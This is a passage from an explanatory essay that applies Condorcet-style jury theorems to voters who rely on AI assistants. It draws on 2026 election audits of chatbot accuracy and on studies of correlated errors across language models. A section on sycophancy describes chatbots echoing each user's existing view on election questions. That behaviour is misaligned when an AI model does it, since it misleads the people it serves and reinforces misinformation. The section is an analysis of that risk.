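|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 72% | 0.755 | Correct |
| Sound | Wrong | 8% | 0.455 | Wrong |
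| Misleading | Right | 18% | 0.58 | Correct |
| Misleading | Wrong | 2% | 0.28 | Wrong |

The majority is now right 90% of the time. The assistant changes the majority's answer from right to wrong in 8% of all decisions and from wrong to right in 18%. The assistant, the reliance rate, and the rise in individual accuracy from 60% to 69% are the same as in the first example. The examples differ only in the judgments the assistant replaces. In the first example, those judgments were independent and their errors would have canceled, while in this one they already tended to be wrong together.

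At this reliance rate, the assistant helps a large electorate if it is right more often than the older sources are sound. An assistant that was right only 75% of the time would lower the majority's accuracy from 80% to 75%, despite being more accurate than the typical resident. So comparing the assistant with the people who use it isn't enough to show whether it helps the electorate.

At a reliance rate of π = 0.1, the assistant changes nothing in a large electorate, because too few people copy it to affect the outcome. The majority is right more often at π = 0.2 than at 0.3. At 0.2, competence is 0.52 both when only the older sources are sound and when only the assistant is right, so the majority fails only if both are wrong, and it is right 98% of the time. The same holds for reliance rates between about 17% and 23%, where neither source has enough influence to mislead the majority when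 the other is right.

That benefit requires the assistant to make different mistakes from the older sources. If it erred only on questions where the older sources were also misleading, perhaps because it had learned from them, the majority at π = 0.2 would be right 90% of the time instead of 98%. At π = 0.3 the overlap makes no difference, because the majority follows the assistant.

### The objection that voters were never independent

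Some people will reply to worries about AI that voters have always copied someone. Rawls doubted that voters judge independently, since public discussion influences them, and Estlund notes that political parties and the national press have wide influence in most democracies. If elections have worked tolerably well despite these influences, an assistant that many people copy may be nothing new.

This objection defeats the argument that AI is harmful simply because it makes votes dependent. It doesn't show that one shared source is as good as another, or that one is as good as several. Suppose a large town has three newspapers with equal readerships, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Residents copy their own paper 30% of the time and otherwise have a 60% chance of being right. If at least one paper is right, residents have on average at least a 52% chance of being right,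 so the majority is correct. All three papers are wrong together only 0.8% of the time, so the majority is right 99.2% of the time.

Then everyone switches from their newspaper to an assistant that is right 95% of the time. Residents copy their source no more often than before, and their individual accuracy rises from 66% to 70.5%. But the majority is now right only 95% of the time and makes about six times as many mistakes, because the three newspapers could offset each other's errors and there is no other source to offset the assistant's.

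If the three papers had all reprinted the same agency reports, though, they would have been right or wrong together. The majority would have been right 80% of the time, and the switch would have raised this to 95%. Whether the switch was good for the town therefore depends on how independent the newspapers were, which we can't learn by counting them.

Parties differ from other opinion leaders because they usually oppose each other. Suppose that two parties always take opposite sides on a question with a correct answer, that half of residents look to each party, and that each resident copies their party 30% of the time. The two groups of copiers cancel out, and the other residents decide the vote. Average competence is then 0.57, so in a large town the majority is right whichever party is wrong. With these numbers, the majority would go wrong only if the party with the correct answer had fewer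 than about 27% of the copiers. An assistant that supporters of both parties trusted would have no such opponent. But in a town where nearly everyone follows one party, an accurate assistant might provide the only opposition.

### Correlation and the effective number of votes

The reliance rate is hard to observe, but the correlation coefficient ρ is a standard measure of how closely votes are related. It is 0 when whether one voter is right is unrelated to whether another is, and 1 when both are always right or wrong together. Karge shows how to express the opinion-leader model in terms of ρ.

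In the model, two voters' results move together only if both copy the leader, which happens with probability π². The covariance between them, an unscaled measure of how much they vary together, is therefore π²q(1 − q), where q(1 − q) is the variance of the leader's own result. To get the correlation, we divide by the variance of a single vote. If μ = πq + (1 − π)p is a voter's overall accuracy, this gives

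ρ = π²q(1 − q) / [μ(1 − μ)].

When the leader and the voters are equally competent, μ equals q, the fraction cancels, and ρ = π². A reliance rate of 30% then gives a correlation of only 0.09. For the assistant that is right 90% of the time, the full formula gives about 0.04, less than half of π², because a source that is rarely wrong varies little.

Correlations this small can be enough to stop a majority from improving on its source. If voters and leader both have a competence of 0.6, the threshold of one sixth corresponds to a correlation of 0.028. Researchers who found a correlation of 0.05 between voters' errors in a survey might report that the errors were nearly independent, but in this model a large majority would be no more accurate than a single voter.

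Correlation also determines the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated votes. If each vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each vote now varies along with n − 1 others. Setting the result equal to the variance of m independent votes gives

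m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.09, the effective number of voters is about 10 in an electorate of 101 and about 11 in an electorate of a million. It can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the electorate.

Putting the effective number of voters into Condorcet's theorem gives the wrong accuracy for the majority. A majority of 11 independent voters with a competence of 0.6 is right 75% of the time. A million voters who copy an equally competent leader 30% of the time also have an effective number of 11, but their majority is right only 60% of the time. If they copied the leader 10% of the time, their effective number would be about 100. A majority of 101 independent voters is right 98% of the time, but the majority of the million voters would be right almost always, because a reliance rate of 10% is below the threshold.

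The formula fails because it matches only the variance. The share of correct votes clusters around a single value when votes are independent, but an opinion leader produces two clusters, one for when the leader is right and one for when it is wrong. The majority's accuracy then depends on whether the lower cluster is above or below one half. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* cites Serguei Kaniovski's more general version of this problem, in which electorates with the same competence and the same correlation between every pair of voters can have very different majority accuracy. The effective number is a useful warning that millions of votes may contain little independent information, but estimating how often the majority will be right also requires knowing where the correlation comes from.

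### Why many local sources do less harm

Friends, colleagues and neighbors influence each other too, so voters' judgments will always be somewhat correlated. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that large electorates can still succeed. For a vote between two options, his theorem has two main conditions. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin, and the average covariance between pairs of voters must shrink to zero as the electorate grows. The probability of a correct majority then approaches one. The theorem also covers votes among many options and estimates of a quantity, such as how high the barrier should be.

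The proof extends the argument for Condorcet's theorem. The variance of the share of correct votes has two parts:

(average variance of a vote)/n + [(n − 1)/n] × (average covariance between two voters).

The first part shrinks to zero as n grows, as it does when votes are independent. If the average covariance also shrinks to zero, the share of correct votes approaches the voters' average competence, which is above one half. Individual pairs of votes can be correlated to any degree, provided that strongly correlated pairs become a negligible fraction of all pairs.

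A source that everyone uses violates Pivato's condition. If the voters and the leader have a competence of 0.6 and the reliance rate is 30%, the covariance is about 0.02 for every pair of voters. A new voter who consults the same source has that covariance with every existing voter, so adding voters doesn't lower the average. The majority may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. At a reliance rate of 10%, for example, the covariance is smaller but not zero, yet the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, because the reliance rate is below the threshold.

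Now suppose that the country consists of 1,000 towns of equal size, each with its own newspaper that makes its own mistakes. Votes within a town are as correlated as before, but only about one pair of voters in 1,000 reads the same paper, so the average covariance is about a thousandth of what it was, and it approaches zero as the number of towns grows. In each vote, about 600 of the papers will be right and 400 wrong, and the share of correct votes nationwide will be close to 60%. The national majority will therefore almost certainly be correct, whereas with one national newspaper of the same quality it would be right only 60% of the time. The majority in a single town's referendum would also be right only 60% of the time, because all of the town's voters read the same paper.

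Pivato shows that social networks can satisfy the condition in the same way. If people are correlated only with those they are directly connected to, it is enough for the average number of connections to grow more slowly than the population. Some people can have a huge number of connections, as long as they are rare enough. The condition fails if any two people have the same fixed chance of being connected regardless of population size, because the average number of connections then grows in proportion to the population.

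The assumption that influence stops at direct connections is a strong one. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* simulates voters who repeatedly imitate or oppose the people they are connected to, so opinions can spread beyond direct connections. Networks dominated by a few highly connected hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people were mostly connected to those near them. In a related result, Pivato shows that an electorate that meets his conditions before deliberating still meets them afterward, provided that no individual is too influential.

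Correlation can also be negative, when one voter is more likely to be right if another is wrong. Negative correlation makes majorities more accurate, and Pivato writes that there can't be too much of it. Following earlier work by Krishna Ladha, he takes this as a strong argument for a free press that exposes voters to different information and opposing opinions. He adds that when voters split into factions, agreement within each faction may reduce the majority's accuracy more than the opposition between factions increases it.

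An AI assistant could act more like one newspaper or more like 1,000, depending on whether its errors differ from town to town. They might differ if people in each town asked about their own river and the assistant drew on local records. But if its mistakes came from something common to all its answers, such as an outdated method for estimating floods, every town that consulted it would tend to be wrong in the same direction. Several competing assistants would help, as several newspapers do, but only to the extent that they made different mistakes.

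## How accurate AI answers are on the questions voters ask

In the opinion-leader model, an assistant's accuracy, q, is a single number. Researchers who tried to measure it during the 2026 US midterms got estimates from under 40% to about 95%, depending on the chatbot, the language, and what they counted as a mistake.

### Audits of election answers

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the largest of these audits in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The firm Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races and came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so that they matched what people type.

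*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a smaller audit, marked answers more strictly. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, wrote a complete answer to each question about voting in ten states, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law, then compared six models' answers with it.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test from early 2024.

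| Audit | Date | What counted as a fault | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | Clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact, questions on how to vote | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate, in English | 12% |
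| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete, in English | 29% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Proof News | early 2024 | Inaccurate, according to most testers | about half |

The 12% and 13.9% figures measure nearly the same thing, and it's reassuring that two teams using different questions got such similar results. The teams disagree more about how many answers could do harm. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner put this at 5.9%, counting answers that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. De la Fuente and colleagues put it at 12%, but their "incomplete" category also includes answers that could get a ballot rejected or a voter turned away. With that category included, up to 29% of answers could lead to a lost vote.

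Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure is a poor measure of how often the answers would mislead readers, because an answer with correct facts and a poor source counts as a failure. An Anthropic spokesperson asked to see the study's data and said the company trains Claude to be politically even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

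Accuracy varies widely between chatbots. On questions about how to vote, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found errors or outdated information in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four chatbots averaged about 7%, assuming each product answered the same number of questions. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%.

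These scores probably understate accuracy in ordinary use in at least one respect, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly for recent changes in election rules. They also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps.

Accuracy has probably improved since 2024, when one model gave testers the false answer that Californians could vote by text message. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026. It reported improvements, but the chatbots still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

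### Lost votes and wrong votes

Most of these audits tested answers about how to vote, whereas the jury theorems are about what people vote for. A resident who is given the wrong deadline can lose her vote without becoming any worse at judging a flood barrier. That is a serious harm to her, but such losses hardly affect the town's decision if they occur at random, because 9,400 voters are practically as reliable as 10,000.

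Lost votes matter more if the people who lose them know something the others don't. In the earlier example with a misleading engineer's report, average competence was 0.52 only because 40% of voters knew the river. If a fifth of those voters missed the deadline and nobody else did, average competence among the remaining voters would drop to 0.49, and the majority in a large electorate would probably be wrong. If only 5.9% of the voters who knew the river missed it, the average would be 0.51 and the majority would probably still be right.

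Losses probably fall unevenly. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers dropped from 71% to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. Meta's model gave accurate and complete answers only 38% of the time. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If the town's Spanish speakers lived mostly by the river, some of the people who had seen it flood might not vote.

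An audit's error rate is also a poor estimate of how often an assistant would be wrong about the barrier itself. An answer might give the wrong year for the last flood but the right odds of another. It might also contain only true facts but leave out the one study that matters. Omissions can also favor one side. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates.

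### Chatbots compared with web search

Velez also said it is important to consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have told them to use a search engine, but he thinks AI tools are becoming more accurate.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports randomized trials comparing chatbots with search engines among 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these issues, chosen at random, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, especially on the issues people had researched. The changes were almost exactly the same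 size with a chatbot as with a search engine, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

This is good evidence that consulting a chatbot can make people better informed, and it counts against the premise that chatbots lower voters' competence. But all four issues are national and widely written about, unlike a flood barrier in one town. AISI also notes that it tested only a few models, in short sessions, in one country and around one election.

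The trials also measured average knowledge, which doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Suppose both tools raise residents' average chance of voting correctly to 60%. If people who search read different pages with unrelated errors, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right. Chatbot users could have the same average if their chance is 62% when the chatbot is right, which is 90% of the time, and 42% when it is wrong. The majority of a large group of them would then be right only 90% of the time. Search users may share errors too, since many read the same top results, so the size of the difference depends on how much each tool's answers vary.

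*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured people's political knowledge and confidence before and after they talked to a chatbot. It found that engagement and efficacy matter more to learning than explanations do, as its subtitle says. This design can't by itself show whether a search would have taught people as much. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned audit that will compare leading models with VoteMate, a tool built for voters.

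### Why average accuracy isn't enough

Towns rarely hold referendums on questions with old, settled answers. Suppose an assistant is right about 98% of settled questions but only 60% of new or local ones, and that one question in ten is new or local. Its average accuracy is then 94%. Residents who trust it from everyday use might copy its answer on the barrier 30% of the time. If they are otherwise right 60% of the time, with independent errors, a large majority would almost certainly have chosen correctly without the assistant. With it, the majority is almost always right when the assistant is right and wrong when it is wrong, so the majority chooses correctly only about 60% of the time.

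The audits suggest that errors do cluster in this way. In tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, 20% of the English answers from DeepSeek's model used outdated information, often from the 2024 election. Chatbots also made errors on local questions. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a *Washington Post* review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Overall, they named the right district in about 41% of cases and a wrong one in about 11%. ChatGPT also told a Missouri voter about a Senate race that wasn't taking place.

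Naming the wrong district is worse than naming none, because a resident who gets no answer can still look elsewhere or use her own judgment, but may stop looking after a confident guess. In the opinion-leader model, an assistant that declined to answer whenever it would otherwise be wrong could never turn a majority against the truth. How often a model guesses instead of declining therefore matters separately from how often it is right. Refusing too often also does harm, because it withholds correct answers from people who need them.

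The false claims in the voter guides usually came from websites that were themselves AI-generated. De la Fuente and colleagues call topics with little authoritative information "data voids" and cite earlier research showing that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting these topics. A local referendum could easily be such a topic, and a few misleading pages about the barrier might make up most of what an assistant finds.

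Chatbots also use different sources when asked about disputed claims. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races. On these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets made up 8.3%. This needn't make the answers worse, since a local reporter may know more about an accusation than an encyclopedia editor does. But voters can infer little about a chatbot's reliability on disputed claims from its record on uncontroversial questions.

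### Answers that agree with the user

A chatbot may also give different people different answers by repeating what each seems to believe, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) lists it among the known limitations of models. A team at MIT has found that election answers can vary by user, but told the *New York Times* that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

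The evidence on plainly false claims is encouraging. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions that assumed, for example, that noncitizens were voting or that voting machines were unsafe. All six usually refuted the claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time, though Meta's and Google's models hedged in 22% and 18% of answers. But each test was a single question, and the researchers warn that a longer conversation could push a model toward the user's view.

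To add the effect of flattery on a majority to the opinion-leader model, let s be the share of questions on which the assistant returns the user's view. A resident who copies such an answer keeps her own view, so the effective reliance rate falls from π to π(1 − s).

Flattery can therefore protect a majority from the assistant's mistakes. In the earlier example, with a competence of 60% and a reliance rate of 30%, the threshold was one sixth. If the assistant flatters its users on more than about 44% of questions, the effective reliance rate falls below one sixth, and the majority of a large group still gets the right answer when the assistant is wrong.

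But flattery does equal damage when residents are already misinformed. Suppose the local paper has misled them, so that alone they are right only 40% of the time. If an assistant gave them the right answer and they copied it 30% of the time, they would be right 58% of the time, and the town would vote the right way. If the assistant flattered them on half of all questions, they would be right only 49% of the time, and the town would still vote the wrong way. A flattering assistant mostly leaves an electorate's judgment as it was, though it may make each voter more certain of it.

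### Whether relying on AI erodes the knowledge behind it

Even an accurate assistant could do harm in the long run if people who rely on it stop producing the knowledge it draws on. Andrew Peterson, quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), introduced the term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026) outlines the mechanism. Models tend to produce text near the center of their training data, so people who rely on them mostly see the center. Their writing then goes into the training data of later models, which narrows the range again.

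Suppose published estimates of flood risk form a bell curve, and an assistant repeats only those within one standard deviation of the average. The spread of the estimates people see falls to 54% of what it was. If people's own estimates then formed a bell curve of that width, and two more generations of assistants did the same, the spread would fall to 16% of the original. The average wouldn't move, so a town that relied on it would lose nothing at first. But if an old flood record later supported one of the extreme estimates, residents might no longer know that anyone had proposed it.

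*RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that answers also narrow, even without retraining, when models look up documents that models wrote. It notes that a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list and then writes the article herself adds to the problem, and that AI-text detectors wouldn't catch her article. People who all consult the same top search results cause similar narrowing, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

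Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study a different mechanism, in which people make less effort to learn. Their model has four main assumptions:

- Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how the river behaves, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as whether a particular cellar floods. Each makes the other more useful.
- The same effort produces both. A resident who measures the river to protect her cellar also adds a reading to the public record.
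- She ignores the benefit of that reading to everyone else when she decides whether to make the effort.
- AI gives advice about her own situation, which replaces some of her effort.

When the assistant tells her what to do about her cellar, she stops measuring and is better off that year. But the public record gets thinner, which makes measuring less useful for everyone else, so more people stop. Suppose 100 residents each add a reading every year and a fifth of the record goes out of date annually. The record settles at 500 useful readings. If half the residents stop, it shrinks toward 250. If half of the rest then stop because the record is thinner, it shrinks toward 125.

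How far this goes depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the response is strong enough, the model can have two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI makes it easier to fall into the outcome with no general knowledge, and above some level of accuracy that is the only stable outcome. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. The MIT Stone Center summarizes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

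A cap on AI accuracy is a drastic policy to base on a conditional result. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how effort responds in this setting, which is crucial to the result, and that a cap is politically and competitively infeasible. It also disputes the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension where AI produces some new data. Knowledge can still collapse to a low level, but not to zero, if AI's data is an imperfect substitute for what people learn. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the model omits overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and that including older people who pass on knowledge would change its stability results.

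The evidence so far supports the first step of the mechanism better than the last. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI. People also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines show that people contribute less, but little knowledge was lost if most of the missing questions were repeats of old ones.

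The model also fits elections imperfectly. Most voters have never measured a river or attended a council meeting, and rely largely on reporters and public agencies for what they know. A complete collapse is unlikely because government gauges keep recording whether or not anyone asks a chatbot about floods. Local journalism is more exposed, because a newspaper may lose the income that pays for its reporting if people read the assistant's answer instead of the article behind it. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations counted by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, more than national outlets did.

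*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a third model, in which people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others while an AI system learns from the population's beliefs and feeds a summary back. Suppose half the town lives on the hill and puts the yearly chance of a flood at 0.4%, while the other half lives by the river and puts it at 1%. If both groups have equally good evidence, the best estimate is 0.7%, which is above the 0.6% break-even point for building a flood barrier. But if people on the hill write more online, and their views therefore count three times as much in training, the assistant answers 0.55%. If everyone moves halfway toward its answer each year, and it is retrained each year, every resident's estimate is below 0.6% after four years, and the town rejects the barrier even though its combined evidence supports building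 it.

If residents had first talked among themselves and agreed on 0.7%, the assistant would have learned that figure no matter how it weighted each group. This helps explain the paper's main result, that some choices of training weights reliably improve learning across a broad range of settings if the AI updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. The paper also finds that replacing specialized local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

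People can also correct a system that has gone wrong if they notice its mistakes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying fails to make a population better off because copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox remained when the simulations added an AI system that learned from the population, but it disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. A voter turned away at a polling place finds out at once that the chatbot was wrong, while a town that rejected a barrier it needed might not find out for decades.

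## Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

The calculations so far treat the assistant as a single source, but residents can ask ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or several others about the flood barrier. Like the three newspapers in the earlier example, these assistants could offset each other's errors if they made mistakes on different questions. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether they do by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

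### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, also public. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

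Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

These chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose one wrong option is a popular misconception and attracts 70% of the people who get a question wrong, while the other two attract 20% and 10%. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong would then choose the same wrong answer 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). So a figure of 60% may partly reflect how the questions were written.

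Kim and colleagues also found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. They estimate from a regression that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the Helm questions they both miss. Part of this could be a selection effect. The few questions that two strong models both miss probably include a higher share of trick questions and questions with faulty answer keys than the rest of the test.

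*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure, the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In a referendum with two options, there is only one wrong answer, so two assistants that are both wrong must agree. The town therefore needs to know about joint failure, but Kim and colleagues' main measure is error agreement.

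### Majority votes among models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

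The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had the same error rates but made their errors independently. On two similar tasks, the majority did worse than the best model.

The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people, so a model that gave an ambiguous sentence a defensible but unusual reading was marked wrong. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine votes were still worth only 2.7 independent ones where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer. Kohli also estimates that ten people's votes on these tasks would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favors people, because their own majority defined the right answer and so could never be wrong, but it shows that their votes were far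 from independent too.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on questions closer to those a voter might ask. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law without internet access. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

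The average model was right only about 75% of the time, and the majority answer was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would therefore gain from following the majority, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. The gain is much smaller than it would be if the models made their mistakes independently, since the majority of 15 independent models with an accuracy of 75% would be right about 98% of the time.

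They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence because each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found that four models mostly made major errors on different passages when translating Buddhist texts from Pali into English. Of the 150 passages with a major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation. However, the researchers assessed only translations that were unusual enough to cross a set threshold, so they may have missed shared errors in the rest.

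### Why models fail together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasts, suggests three possible causes:

- Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models learn the same misconceptions.
- Developers then refine the models using people's ratings of their answers, and raters may reward similar habits everywhere.
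- Nearly all the models use the same basic design, the transformer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) add in *Artificial Hivemind* that models may have learned from text that other models generated. None of these studies can establish how much each cause contributes.

Sharing a developer seems to make models only a little more likely to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that it raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was only 0.05 higher for models from the same developer than for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Residents who choose assistants from different companies therefore get less variety than they might expect.

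Manrique and colleagues found that models clustered by ability rather than by developer, but their measure counted agreement on both right and wrong answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, so strong models would look alike even if they never made the same mistake.

Models sometimes make the same mistake because of the question itself. All 15 models got five of the questions about Colombian law wrong. One of these depended on a document that the models hadn't been given, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed doctrine. In the other two, the right choice was "both" or "none". A question about the barrier could easily depend on a missing document too. If the only good study of the river is a paper report in the town hall, every assistant will lack it, however differently their developers trained them.

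### How much error a panel can remove

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculated how accurate a majority could become if a committee of AI systems grew without limit. In their model, each member's answer depends on a hidden score, which combines a component shared by all members with one specific to that member. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the score's variance that comes from the shared component.

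In a very large committee, the members' own components cancel out. The majority is wrong whenever the common component is bad enough to make each member more likely wrong than right. If each member has accuracy p, this happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The idea is the same as in the competence-sensitive jury theorem, where a large majority fails whenever the facts mislead.

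To estimate ρ, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. If each model is right 80% of the time, the formula gives a committee of unlimited size an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for a single model, so about 70% of the error would remain. The correlation varied a lot between pairs of models, and across most of the measured range, between 21% and 90% of the error would remain.

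A latent correlation is higher than the ordinary correlation between models' errors. For models that are 80% accurate, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.37, which is close to Kohli's 0.39. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a more diverse panel of ten open-weight models, whose average correlation of 0.21 makes them worth about 3.5 independent models.

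Asking the same model a question again does little to correct its mistakes. Li and Hai found a median latent correlation of 1.00 between repeated answers from one model, and taking the majority of three answers barely reduced its errors.

Shared errors also make unanimous answers less reassuring. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, simulated 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time:

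| Latent correlation | How often all 14 advisers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 20 million questions |
| 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 66 |

At a correlation of 0.5, all 14 advisers are also right together on about 20% of questions, so a unanimous answer is wrong about 7% of the time. If the advisers were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 140,000 times. The advisers here are simulated, but Kohli found a similar rate in a panel of nine real models, which were wrong 9% of the time when they all agreed.

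A second opinion can still be useful. Suppose a resident asks two assistants a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors have a latent correlation of 0.6, they disagree on about 12% of questions, so she knows to look further in those cases. When they agree, they are wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 10% if she asked only one assistant.

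### Higher correlation with fewer shared errors

If more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, progress in AI might seem to make the problem worse. But correlation measures how closely errors coincide relative to how common they are, and a majority can only be misled by errors that occur. For two models that each have an error rate of e and an error correlation of ρ (the ordinary kind), the probability that both are wrong is

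e² + ρe(1 − e).

Here is an example with an older and a newer pair of models:

| | Error rate of each model | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 30% | 0.3 | 15.3% |
| Newer pair | 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% |

The correlation has doubled, but the newer models are wrong together only a fifth as often. When one is wrong, though, the chance that the other is also wrong has risen from 51% to 62%. A resident who gets a wrong answer from a newer model is therefore more likely to have a second model confirm it.

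Kohli's results include a real case of this. When the nine models judged which of two AI responses was better, their errors were more correlated than on the sentence task (0.44 versus 0.39), but the majority was wrong less often (7% of the time versus 28%).

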